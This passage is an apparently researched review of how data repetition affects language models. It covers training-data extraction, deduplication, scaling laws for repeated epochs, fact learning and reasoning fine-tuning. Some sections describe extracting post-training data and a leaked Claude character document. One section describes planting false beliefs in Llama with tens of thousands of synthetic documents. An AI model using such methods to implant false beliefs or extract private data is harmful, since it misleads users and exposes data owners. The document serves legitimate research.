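The distinction hardly matters to a competitor if the extracted text is as useful as the original. Barbero and colleagues post-trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a model trained on the original data. The two did about equally well on most of eight benchmarks. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on school mathematics (78% against 74%) but much lower on following instructions (50% against 66%). Gemini 2.5 had filtered and processed the extracted examples, which may account for some of their quality.

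A model can leak training questions even from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way, generated some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during that training.

Repetition may explain part of what leaked. Examples were more likely to leak if similar texts had appeared in pretraining or midtraining, or if the post-training data contained several versions of the same problem. This fits what Shilov and colleagues found about near duplicates. However, Barbero and colleagues did not vary the number of copies, and they say it is hard to tell exactly why some examples leak more than others. Barbero and colleagues' method works only on open models, because companies control the formatting markers in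 their own chatbots.

A closed model has leaked training text of this kind too. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a document about the character and values the company wanted it to have. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said that most of the recovered versions were "pretty faithful" to the original but not always accurate. Anthropic published the full text in January 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens. Askell did not give a figure in that statement for how often the document appeared in training, so the case does not show that repetition caused the leak.

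### Is verbatim leakage overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in "Position: Privacy is not just memorization!" that researchers worry too much about models reproducing pretraining data verbatim. They write that text with fewer than four copies poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk, because developers train on enormous and varied datasets for very few epochs. They make an exception for fine-tuning and post-training, which use smaller datasets, repeat them more often and come at the end of training.

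They consider other threats more serious. Companies keep users' conversations for years, agents with access to private files can leak them, and AI search tools can assemble a profile of someone from scattered public pages. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in the hidden code of a web page, and websites often ask for pet names in security questions. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they reviewed, 48% dealt with leakage of training data and only 2% with leaks through agents.

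The Hubble results mostly support them on text that appears once. Membership inference barely beat chance on such text, and an attacker who knew only a name recovered much less than one who knew most of the record. Facts that are still on a public web page are also far easier to find by searching than to extract from a model. The leakage of post-training data fits their exception.

However, one of their supporting arguments seems to be wrong. They cite the Stanford study on single exposures for the claim that models memorize less word for word as their command of language improves, but that study found that later checkpoints memorized more than earlier ones. The limit of four copies is also unlikely to hold for every model, because larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text.

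The bigger problem is that sensitive text often has many copies. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a scan of Common Crawl from December 2024 that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page. The scan shows that private information is not always rare in the training data. It doesn't show that any model memorized the passwords or keys, and two or three copies would probably not be enough for that. Books are a clearer counterexample, since Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce whole novels from its pretraining data.

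Their argument is therefore convincing about research priorities and about records that appear once in a large corpus. It is much weaker for repeated text, and for information that has since disappeared from the web, because a model may be one of the few places left to find that information.

### What deduplication leaves exposed

Deduplication greatly reduces leakage of repeated passages, but it can leave repeated facts in the data. A phone number that appears on ten pages stays in the data ten times if the text around it differs, and the number itself is far too short to reach the 50-token threshold for exact substring matching. The reworded biographies in Hubble suggest that this gap is serious, because varied wordings made facts easier to retrieve from a name alone. A developer who wants to protect phone numbers or access keys has to search for them directly.

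Deduplication also keeps records that appear only once. These are usually a small risk in a large pretraining corpus, but if a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer emails for ten epochs, the model trains on each email ten times, even if every email is unique. Fine-tuning can also restore a model's recall of text from earlier training.

Removing some records could make others easier to extract. Suppose 20 staff pages are identical except that each ends with a different phone number. A model trained on all of them has to divide its probability among 20 endings. If a near-duplicate filter keeps only one page, the model can concentrate that probability on the remaining number. But it also trains on the shared text only a twentieth as often and so learns it less well. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. The tenfold reduction that Lee and colleagues measured is a total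 for all copied text, so the risk could still have risen for a few records.

Deduplication can also reveal what a private dataset contains. A Bloom filter never misses an exact repeat, so someone who obtained the filter and knew all of a sentence except a six-digit code could test all million possible codes. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the filter would wrongly accept about 1,000 codes but rule out the other 99.9%. A stored index of MinHash signatures would allow a similar check for whole documents.

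An outsider without these files might still find evidence that a document is in the dataset by publishing a close copy of it with a distinctive phrase added. If the document is there, the developer's filter may discard the copy as a duplicate, and the model will show no sign of having been trained on the phrase. The result would be weak evidence, because the filter might keep the copy and discard the original, or the developer might never have collected the copy.

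## What repetition does to performance on new text

Besides causing leakage, repeated text can make a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. In controlled experiments, this harm has ranged from almost nothing to the equivalent of losing a third of the computing power used in training. Training on a whole corpus two to four times does little harm if the corpus is large for the size of the model. Repeating a small part of it a hundred times can do much more, because the copies also interfere with what the model learns from the rest of the data.

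### Two early results

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small set of texts repeated many times. When this set contained 100 million tokens (0.1% of the total) and the model saw it 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as one with 400 million. The harm was smaller when the model saw the repeated texts far more or far fewer than 100 times.

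Their explanation starts from some rough numbers. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, the 400-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.2, and memorized text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorizing the repeated texts takes up so much of the larger model's capacity that it predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model. Its average loss on the training data is then:

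0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

Training reduces the average loss, so it favours memorizing the repeated texts even though the model gets worse at new text. This trade-off arises only if the repeated set is small enough to memorize but large enough to use a lot of the model's capacity. In the experiments, performance on new text suffered most at about the point where the loss on the repeated texts approached zero.

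Repeating training data did the most harm to models' ability to copy text they had just seen. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel 11 times in a row, which should be easy to predict after the first copy. With only 3% of training tokens repeated, at the most harmful number of copies, models did about as well on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary new text, the same repetition reduced their effective size by at most 15%.

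Models copy from a prompt partly by using induction heads. These are pairs of attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. Each pair finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Repeated training data weakened the step that finds the earlier occurrence as much as making the model 32% smaller would have. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't determine whether the induction heads had become less active or other heads were interfering with them. The damage is easy to see in one-layer models, which copy in a simpler way. For the last three mentions of "Potters" in a test paragraph, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%.

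A year later, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, reported much smaller costs. They repeated the whole corpus instead of a small part of it. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained once on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size trained four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss on new text was only 0.5% higher. From a large set of such runs, they derived a formula for how much fresh text U unique tokens are worth after R epochs:

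effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))]

In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. The formula doesn't account for harm from extra epochs, although the loss of some of the team's own models rose partway through training, including models trained for 44 epochs. The team left this out because they expected suitable regularization (methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely) could prevent it.

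These two results are compatible, since four passes over 44 billion tokens is very different from 100 passes over 100 million. But Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their small models had far more text per parameter than their large ones. This made it hard to tell how much of the damage would remain if the amount of text suited each model's size.

### The most harmful number of copies

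*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, released in June 2026, describes a new version of the experiment with six model sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on educational web pages, with 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. In every run with repetition, repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens. Only the number of copies per document varied, so more copies meant a smaller pool of repeated documents.

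The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (20 × 344 million). If repeated documents make up a tenth of that, or 690 million tokens, they come from a pool of 69 million tokens at 10 copies each, or 690,000 tokens at 1,000 copies each. The loss on new text peaked at about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens.

Across the whole experiment, the worst loss was between 1% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. That sounds minor, but reducing loss takes a lot of computation. From models trained without repetition, the researchers fitted a curve relating loss to C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

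loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

The largest model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. For two-thirds as many operations, the curve gives 3.01, which is only 2.6% higher. The model's loss was about the same as this at the most harmful number of copies, so repetition had wasted a third of the computation. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the waste would have been about 10%, so they must also have made the other 90% of the tokens less useful.

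The smallest model, with 34 million parameters, did worst at about 1,400 copies of a pool of only 50,000 tokens, and wasted 19% of its computation. Larger models therefore reach their worst point with far fewer copies of a much larger pool. The fitted trend is:

most harmful number of copies ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

N is the number of parameters. At about 60 billion parameters, this formula gives one copy, which is not repetition, so the trend can't continue unchanged to the largest models. The researchers also ran each setting only once, used a single corpus and never varied the 10% share. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is more reliable because it appeared across 25 combinations of model size and training length.

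The harm that duplicates do to performance on new text depends on both their share of the corpus and the number of copies of each document.

### Why an intermediate number of copies does the most harm

The same pattern appears in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* considers a model that is given only some of the features that affect the answer. In any finite sample, the missing features correlate by chance with the available ones, and the model fits these correlations as if they were real effects. Across many different examples, the chance correlations mostly cancel out, but copies of one example all have the same values for the missing features, so their errors add up.

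A simple average shows how this works. The average of 100 independent measurements has 1/100, or 0.010, of the variance of a single measurement. If 10 of the 100 are copies of one measurement, the figure becomes:

(90 × 1² + 1 × 10²) / 100² = 0.019

Deleting the nine extra copies would give 0.011. The copies make the result worse because they give one measurement's error ten times the weight of any other.

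For the regression, the expected error on new examples is proportional to:

1 + tr[(Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹ (Cᵤ + r²C_d) (Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹]

Here r is the number of copies, and the matrices Cᵤ and C_d summarize the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples. The trace, tr, adds up the error over all the weights the learner estimates. The r² term corresponds to the 10² in the average.

An average is a single number, so extra copies always make it worse. A regression has many coefficients, and each distinct example can distort them in only one direction. If repeats make up a fixed share of the data, more copies of each example mean fewer distinct examples. A large pool with a few copies of each example does little harm because no example has much extra weight. A tiny pool with thousands of copies of each example distorts the fit in only a few directions. The harm is greatest between these extremes,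 where the pool is large enough to affect much of the fit and each example still has a lot of weight.

In simulations, giving the learner more visible features moved the worst case to larger pools, much as increasing a language model's size does. This suggests that the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. However, the regression can't be used to predict how many copies will harm a real model, and it doesn't test the idea that memorization uses up capacity.

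### What extra epochs cost

Developers more often train on a whole dataset a few times than on a small part of it a hundred times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of this with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. For each run with repetition, they trained a model of the same size on the same number of tokens with no repeats. The difference in loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

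z = (R − 1) × N / U

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens, so z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Bits per byte is the loss spread over the bytes of the text, and these models have a total loss of around 1. Take a model with 300 million parameters trained for four epochs:

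| Unique tokens | z | Extra loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 3 × 0.3 / 6 = 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 billion | 3 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 0.04 |

With 6 billion unique tokens, the extra loss is barely above 0.002, the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as meaningful. With half a billion, it is about 14 times as large, or around 4% of the total loss. The popular rule that training for four epochs adds almost no loss therefore holds only when there is enough unique text for the size of the model. The run by Muennighoff and colleagues had enough, with z at about 0.6, and this formula gives it an extra loss of about 0.01.

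A developer who has run out of text can't choose fresh data, so a more useful comparison is with stopping after one epoch. Chai and Xiong calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement as the extra epochs. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. Their value then fell with each further epoch. The critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones, was roughly:

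critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. Over four epochs on 6 billion unique tokens, the 300-million-parameter model trains on 24 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter, which gives a critical count of about 8. With half a billion unique tokens, the total is 2 billion and the critical count is about 4. Four epochs is therefore well below the critical count with the larger dataset but almost at it with the smaller one.

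With a fixed supply of text, more computation eventually stops helping. For half a billion unique tokens, the fitted formulas give the lowest loss with a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range the study covered, enlarging this model or training it for more epochs would raise the loss.

The arrangement of the copies also matters. Repeating each chunk of data many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the copies over successive epochs. In another test, Chai and Xiong held the amount of unique text and the number of extra exposures constant, and found that taking a third of the training tokens from texts seen four times was slightly worse (by 0.004 bits per byte) than taking half of them from texts seen twice. This agrees with the finding that the same number of repeats can do more harm when they fall on fewer documents.

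### Counting the harm as well as the benefit

The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues can't describe runs in which repetition makes a model worse. For 80 of their runs with repeated data, Chai and Xiong also trained the same model for a single epoch on the same text, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss than the single-epoch run.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with this in May 2026 by adding a penalty for overfitting:

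loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

E is the loss from the part of language that no model can predict, the A term is the loss from having too small a model, and the B term is the loss from too little training. The formula counts repeated tokens in D as if they were new, so they still help, but each extra epoch also adds to the penalty. This penalty is a constant P times the z that Chai and Xiong later used. The formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the older formula. In a more flexible version, each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

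Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether the formula leads to better decisions. They set limits of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, then trained the model that each formula predicted would do best.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens count as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
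| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

This is better evidence than a close fit to past runs, and the new formula also did better in the two other settings Lovelace and colleagues tried. It reverses the 2023 advice to put extra computation mainly into more epochs instead of a larger model. They trace that advice to Muennighoff and colleagues' decision to take the basic part of their formula from another team's models, even though it fitted their own models poorly. When that part is fitted to their own runs, the older formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

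The harm from repetition also depends on the training method. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the penalty P by about 70%. Stronger weight decay made models worse after a single epoch but improved them when text was scarce enough. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their figures may overstate the harm from repetition in ordinary training.

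### Repeating good text from one domain

Developers repeat their best text more than the rest. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selective repetition in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* by mixing web text that the model saw once with text from one of four domains. Counted without repeats, the domain text made up 2.5% to 10% of each run, and the model saw it one to seven times. The run length was fixed, so each extra pass over the domain text replaced some of the web text.

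| Domain | Passes that gave the lowest loss on new text from that domain |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medicine | 3 to 4 |

These figures show that a fifth pass over mathematics improves the model's mathematics more than the web pages it replaces would, but not that it is as good as new mathematics. When Li and colleagues compared repeated text with fresh text from the same domain, the fresh text was always better. The difference was small for mathematics up to four passes, but models got clearly worse at Wikipedia text after more than two passes.

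The best number of passes is probably lower in an ordinary training run. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, towards the end of training, but Li and colleagues held it constant for most of the run. In a separate test, they found that models tolerated the most repetition with a constant rate and the least when the reduction began early. The Olmo 3 team repeated its mathematical pages and code slightly less than these figures suggest.

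When Li and colleagues replaced unique mathematical text with repeated mathematical text, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed. However, they kept the amount of web text constant, so a developer who cuts web text to make room for more passes over mathematics could still make the model worse at other subjects.

It isn't clear which kinds of text can be repeated most before performance suffers. Li and colleagues found that more predictable domains, those with a lower loss, benefited from more passes. Chai and Xiong found that performance deteriorated faster with more predictable sources, and their models did best with about three epochs of code, compared with about four of web text. Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, whereas Li and colleagues' models also saw plenty of fresh web text, which may have limited overfitting. Li and colleagues' correlation also comes from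 only four domains. A developer would do better to test a particular dataset than to rely on either finding.

### Do larger models suffer more?

Published results seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition, largely because researchers hold different things constant as the models grow. In the formula for z, the number of parameters matters only in relation to the amount of unique text. Making a model ten times larger raises z about tenfold if the text stays the same, but leaves z about the same if the amount of unique text also grows tenfold.

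Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the unique target text constant at 100 million tokens, repeated it, and mixed it with general web text in a fixed proportion. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters but worse for one with 520 million, even though the 16-pass run was twice as long. Li and colleagues increased both the unique domain text and the total training text in proportion to model size, and the best number of passes rose slightly.

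Chai and Xiong ran experiments of both kinds:

| Study | What stays the same as models grow | What happens in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion unique tokens | The best number of epochs falls from about 15 (127 million parameters) to 4 (2 billion) |
| Wang and Kanamori | 100 million unique tokens in the target corpus | The best number of passes falls |
| Chai and Xiong | 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | The best number of epochs for web text stays at about 4 |
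| Chai and Xiong | 20 training tokens per parameter, half of them from text seen 8 times | The extra loss on web text falls by a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Unique and total tokens per parameter | The best number of passes rises slightly |

Larger models do slightly better in the last two rows, possibly because of their embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a vector. These count towards N but make up a smaller share of a larger model, so z falls a little even when the other ratios stay the same.

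Li and colleagues argue that their design is closer to practice because developers train larger models on more text. That is true of web text, but they also point out that good domain text is scarce, so its supply may not grow with the model. Their experiments partly answer this objection, because the best number of passes hardly changed when the unique domain text fell from a tenth of the training tokens to a fortieth. A model four times larger might therefore be able to repeat the same domain text just as often, provided that the web text grows too.

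The total amount of training text also limits how far the 2022 results apply to later models. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted significant harm from repeating data only twice. But the prediction assumes only 100 billion training tokens, less than one per parameter, and they noted that developers were already using more.

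Whether repetition appears to harm larger models more can also depend on the unit of measurement. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, the worst-case waste of computation rose from 19% in the smallest model to 33% in the largest, although training text grew in proportion to model size. By the study's fitted curve, the corresponding increase in loss was about 0.17 in the smallest model and 0.08 in the largest. Larger models are on a flatter part of the curve, where a small improvement in loss takes a lot of extra computation, so undoing the largest model's smaller increase would take proportionally more computation.

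These differences matter when a developer uses small models to plan a large one. Wang and Kanamori took the best number of passes for a model with 80 million parameters and used it for one with 520 million, with the same target corpus. The loss was higher than with the best choice they had shortlisted for the larger model, by 0.85 on medical abstracts and 2.49 on court decisions, which are very large differences. Li and colleagues' method, which gives the small model proportionally less text, should be much safer.

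None of these studies used a model close to the size of a frontier model, and their estimates of the harm from repetition cover only exact repeats. Work by Kazdan and colleagues suggests that large models also treat semantic duplicates as repeats. If so, extra epochs will hurt a large model's performance on new text more than z predicts.

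## Repeated copies and varied wordings in learning facts and skills

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts new text, but not whether it can use what it has learned, for example to answer a question about someone whose biography it has memorized. A model that has seen a text many times in the same words can usually complete that text, but it may be unable to use the facts anywhere else. Varied wordings help the model use the facts in other contexts, and varied kinds of documents help more. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions seems to be an exception, because many passes over a small set can work better than one pass over a much larger set.

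### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as which city someone was born in, and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test but not on questions about them, so they could answer only by drawing on the biographies.

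In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on a single fixed biography per person answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since many of the employers were in New York. Models trained on five biographies per person, with different wordings and the sentences in random order, answered more than 96.6% correctly. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem with fixed biographies, even though the models had memorized the texts.

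To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover a person's details from the model's internal activations. In models trained on varied biographies, the probes could recover nearly all the details from the activations at the person's name. In models trained on fixed biographies, the information was spread across the other words of the biography, so the models needed those words in the prompt.

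This supports the earlier explanation for Hubble's reworded biographies, that varied texts teach a model to connect each fact with the name. Shuffling the sentences helps because the university sometimes comes first, and then the name is the only cue. Another Hubble result fits this account. Wei and colleagues trained models on identical biographies, then prompted them with only a name and nationality. The models were generally worse at details that came later in the biography, except for email addresses and random identifiers.

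The 9.7% figure comes from an extreme case, in which a model has never seen anything except one biography per person before fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to make fixed biographies more useful without rewording them:

- They mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%.
- They gave varied biographies to only some of the people. This substantially improved accuracy on the others, who still had one biography each.

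Both results suggest that a model can learn a general way of storing facts under a person's name and apply it to people whom the training data describes in only one form. Web training data contains many questions about famous people and many differently worded accounts of them, so a model trained on it should handle a fact with a single wording better than these small models did.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted new facts into the pretraining of OLMo-7B after it had already trained on ordinary text. The facts appeared either as exact copies or as paraphrases, and the researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct words in test sentences. Exact copies raised this probability more at first, on every type of test, but the model also forgot them faster. After 2,000 training steps,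 the gains from exact copies and paraphrases were similar. The experiment doesn't show whether paraphrases would have produced larger gains in a longer run.

The gap between copies and paraphrases is much smaller here than in the biography experiments. One likely reason is that OLMo-7B had already learned from varied text how to store and retrieve facts. The tests also differed, and answering a question is harder than assigning a high probability to the right word in a sentence.

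In Hubble, rewording the biographies helped the 8-billion-parameter model when the prompt gave only a name. But when the prompt supplied all of the original text except the missing detail, this model chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings could not write out the details, so the benefit of rewording may depend on model size.

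### Varied wordings and varied documents

Rewording a text changes how it states a fact but not necessarily what it connects the fact with. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated variety in wording from variety in connections by teaching Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, all consistent with a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

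They then tested the model in two ways. Some questions asked about the fact directly. Others never mentioned it, but the answer would be different if the fact were true:

- A practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- A question about consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
- A rough numerical estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run and so how long they last.

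Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that were ambiguous.

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. When questioned directly, a model trained on these paraphrases gave the false temperature about as readily as one trained on many kinds of document. But on tests of how far the fact had spread into the model's other knowledge, using more prompts greatly increased the share of answers that fitted the false fact. Testing only whether a model can state a fact can therefore miss most of the difference between paraphrases and varied documents.

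Slocum and colleagues also tested exact repetition by training on fewer documents for more epochs, with the number of training steps fixed. For plausible facts, the model accepted the false fact just as often after training on a much smaller set of documents. Repetition worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. For one such fact, the model gave answers that fitted it 50% of the time after training on 2,000 documents seen 20 times each, compared with 80% after training on 40,000 documents seen once. The two experiments suggest that for a plausible fact, the variety of documents matters more than their number. However, the main repetition results measure how often the model accepted a fact, and repetition may do more harm on the indirect tests.

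The effectiveness of such documents also depends on qualities other than variety. When Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise a set of poor documents, greater consistency and more direct statements of the fact helped substantially, while added realism helped much less. They worked with isolated facts and note that larger systems of belief, or beliefs about what is right, might behave differently.

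Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit to paraphrasing in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B the contents of 265 stories. They generated up to 700 million tokens, about 400 times the length of the originals. Rephrasing helped at first, but the gains levelled off. They suspect that the new versions varied in style but covered much the same topics. Combining three methods of generating documents helped very little.

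When Han and colleagues mixed documents with questions and answers, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens. It rose faster when they had each document focus on a particular question about the story. Even questions about unrelated medical documents helped the model learn from the stories, though questions about the stories helped more. This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found when they mixed questions into pretraining. In both cases, the models seem to have learned from the questions how to recall facts, including facts that no question had covered.

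### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions often end up in training data because people publish them online. Wei and colleagues found that, in Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Book passages needed more copies to show a clear effect. In HellaSwag and PIQA, the model only has to choose between a few given answers, so a small change in probability can change its choice if two of them are nearly tied.

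Learning these answers did little to improve accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks. Wei and colleagues compared the models with standard ones on questions absent from both sets of training data. Accuracy was slightly higher on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but lower on other versions of HellaSwag and on WinoGrande.

WinoGrande shows most clearly what the models had learned. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so, which reverses the answer. An invented pair would be:

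- The atlas didn't fit on the shelf because the ___ was too big. (atlas)
- The atlas didn't fit on the shelf because the ___ was too small. (shelf)

When Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair, the models did worse on the other sentence than on unrelated sentences they had never seen. A model that has memorized "atlas" as the answer to the first sentence may give it for the second, where it is wrong. Changing the format also caused errors. When the researchers inserted questions in multiple-choice form but tested the models by filling in the blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

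Rewording did not solve this problem. Wei and colleagues trained two models on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and both did no better than guessing on the original questions. Rewording had helped the larger model learn the biographies, possibly because every version of a biography contains the person's name, which gives the model a fixed cue. A reworded exam question may have little in common with the original. The models were also weak on MMLU to begin with. The standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%, so a more capable model might learn more from the paraphrases.

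### When repeating a small set works better

Developers teach models to reason at length by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, which are often written by a stronger model and can run to thousands of tokens each. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training once on many such solutions with training many times on a few. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on solutions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. In the main comparison, every run had 51,200 updates with one example each, so runs with fewer distinct examples trained for more epochs.

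The table gives average accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51,200, once each | 17.7% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3,200, 16 times each | 42.3% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51,200, once each | 12.3% | 11.2% | 21.6% |
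| Qwen3 8B | 3,200, 16 times each | 30.6% | 31.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51,200, once each | 6.5% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3,200, 16 times each | 19.2% | 18.8% | 39.3% |

Repetition roughly doubled or tripled most of the scores. If anything, the comparison favoured the single pass, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by testing which worked best for a single pass.

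The best number of epochs depended on the model. Olmo 3 7B's average score on the three tests stayed at about 39% from 16 epochs to 128, while Qwen3 4B's peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128. All three models stopped improving at about the point where they had memorized their training examples, ranking the correct token first at nearly every position.

Much of the improvement came from finishing more responses. Each response could use up to 30,000 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that limit got no credit. On GPQA, Olmo 3 7B finished only 31% of its responses after the single pass, and 43% of the finished ones were correct. After 16 epochs on the smaller set, it finished 99%, and 41% of those were correct. Repetition therefore seems to have taught the model to reach a conclusion more than it improved its reasoning. These figures may understate the improvement in reasoning,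 since the questions the first model finished were probably easier than average.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar advantage for repetition in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over about 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000 solutions raised the score to 66.0%, so more variety helped when the number of passes stayed the same, although this run processed eight times as many examples in total. The advantage of repetition therefore applies when a developer has a fixed amount of training available, and doesn't show that extra examples are useless.

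These findings are consistent with the earlier results on held-out loss. Kopiczko and colleagues also measured loss on held-out solutions and, as in the earlier work, it rose substantially with more epochs. But a model can reach the right answer through a different solution from the held-out one, so higher loss need not mean fewer correct answers.

### Drawing out a skill the model already has

Kopiczko and colleagues did not establish why repetition helps. One explanation they suggest is that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. If so, the examples need to cover little new material, but they must get the model to follow a procedure consistently, such as trying an approach, checking it, going back if it fails and giving an answer. A single pass over varied solutions may be too little practice for the model to adopt the whole procedure, including giving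 an answer at the end.

Several results support this explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well as when they used correct ones. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on solutions with long reasoning for an arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training it on varied mathematics problems with short solutions gave only 17.0%. Training on the game barely helped InternLM2.5 20B, a weaker model, which went from 1.7% to 2.3%. This would be expected if the training can bring out a skill only when the model already has enough of it.

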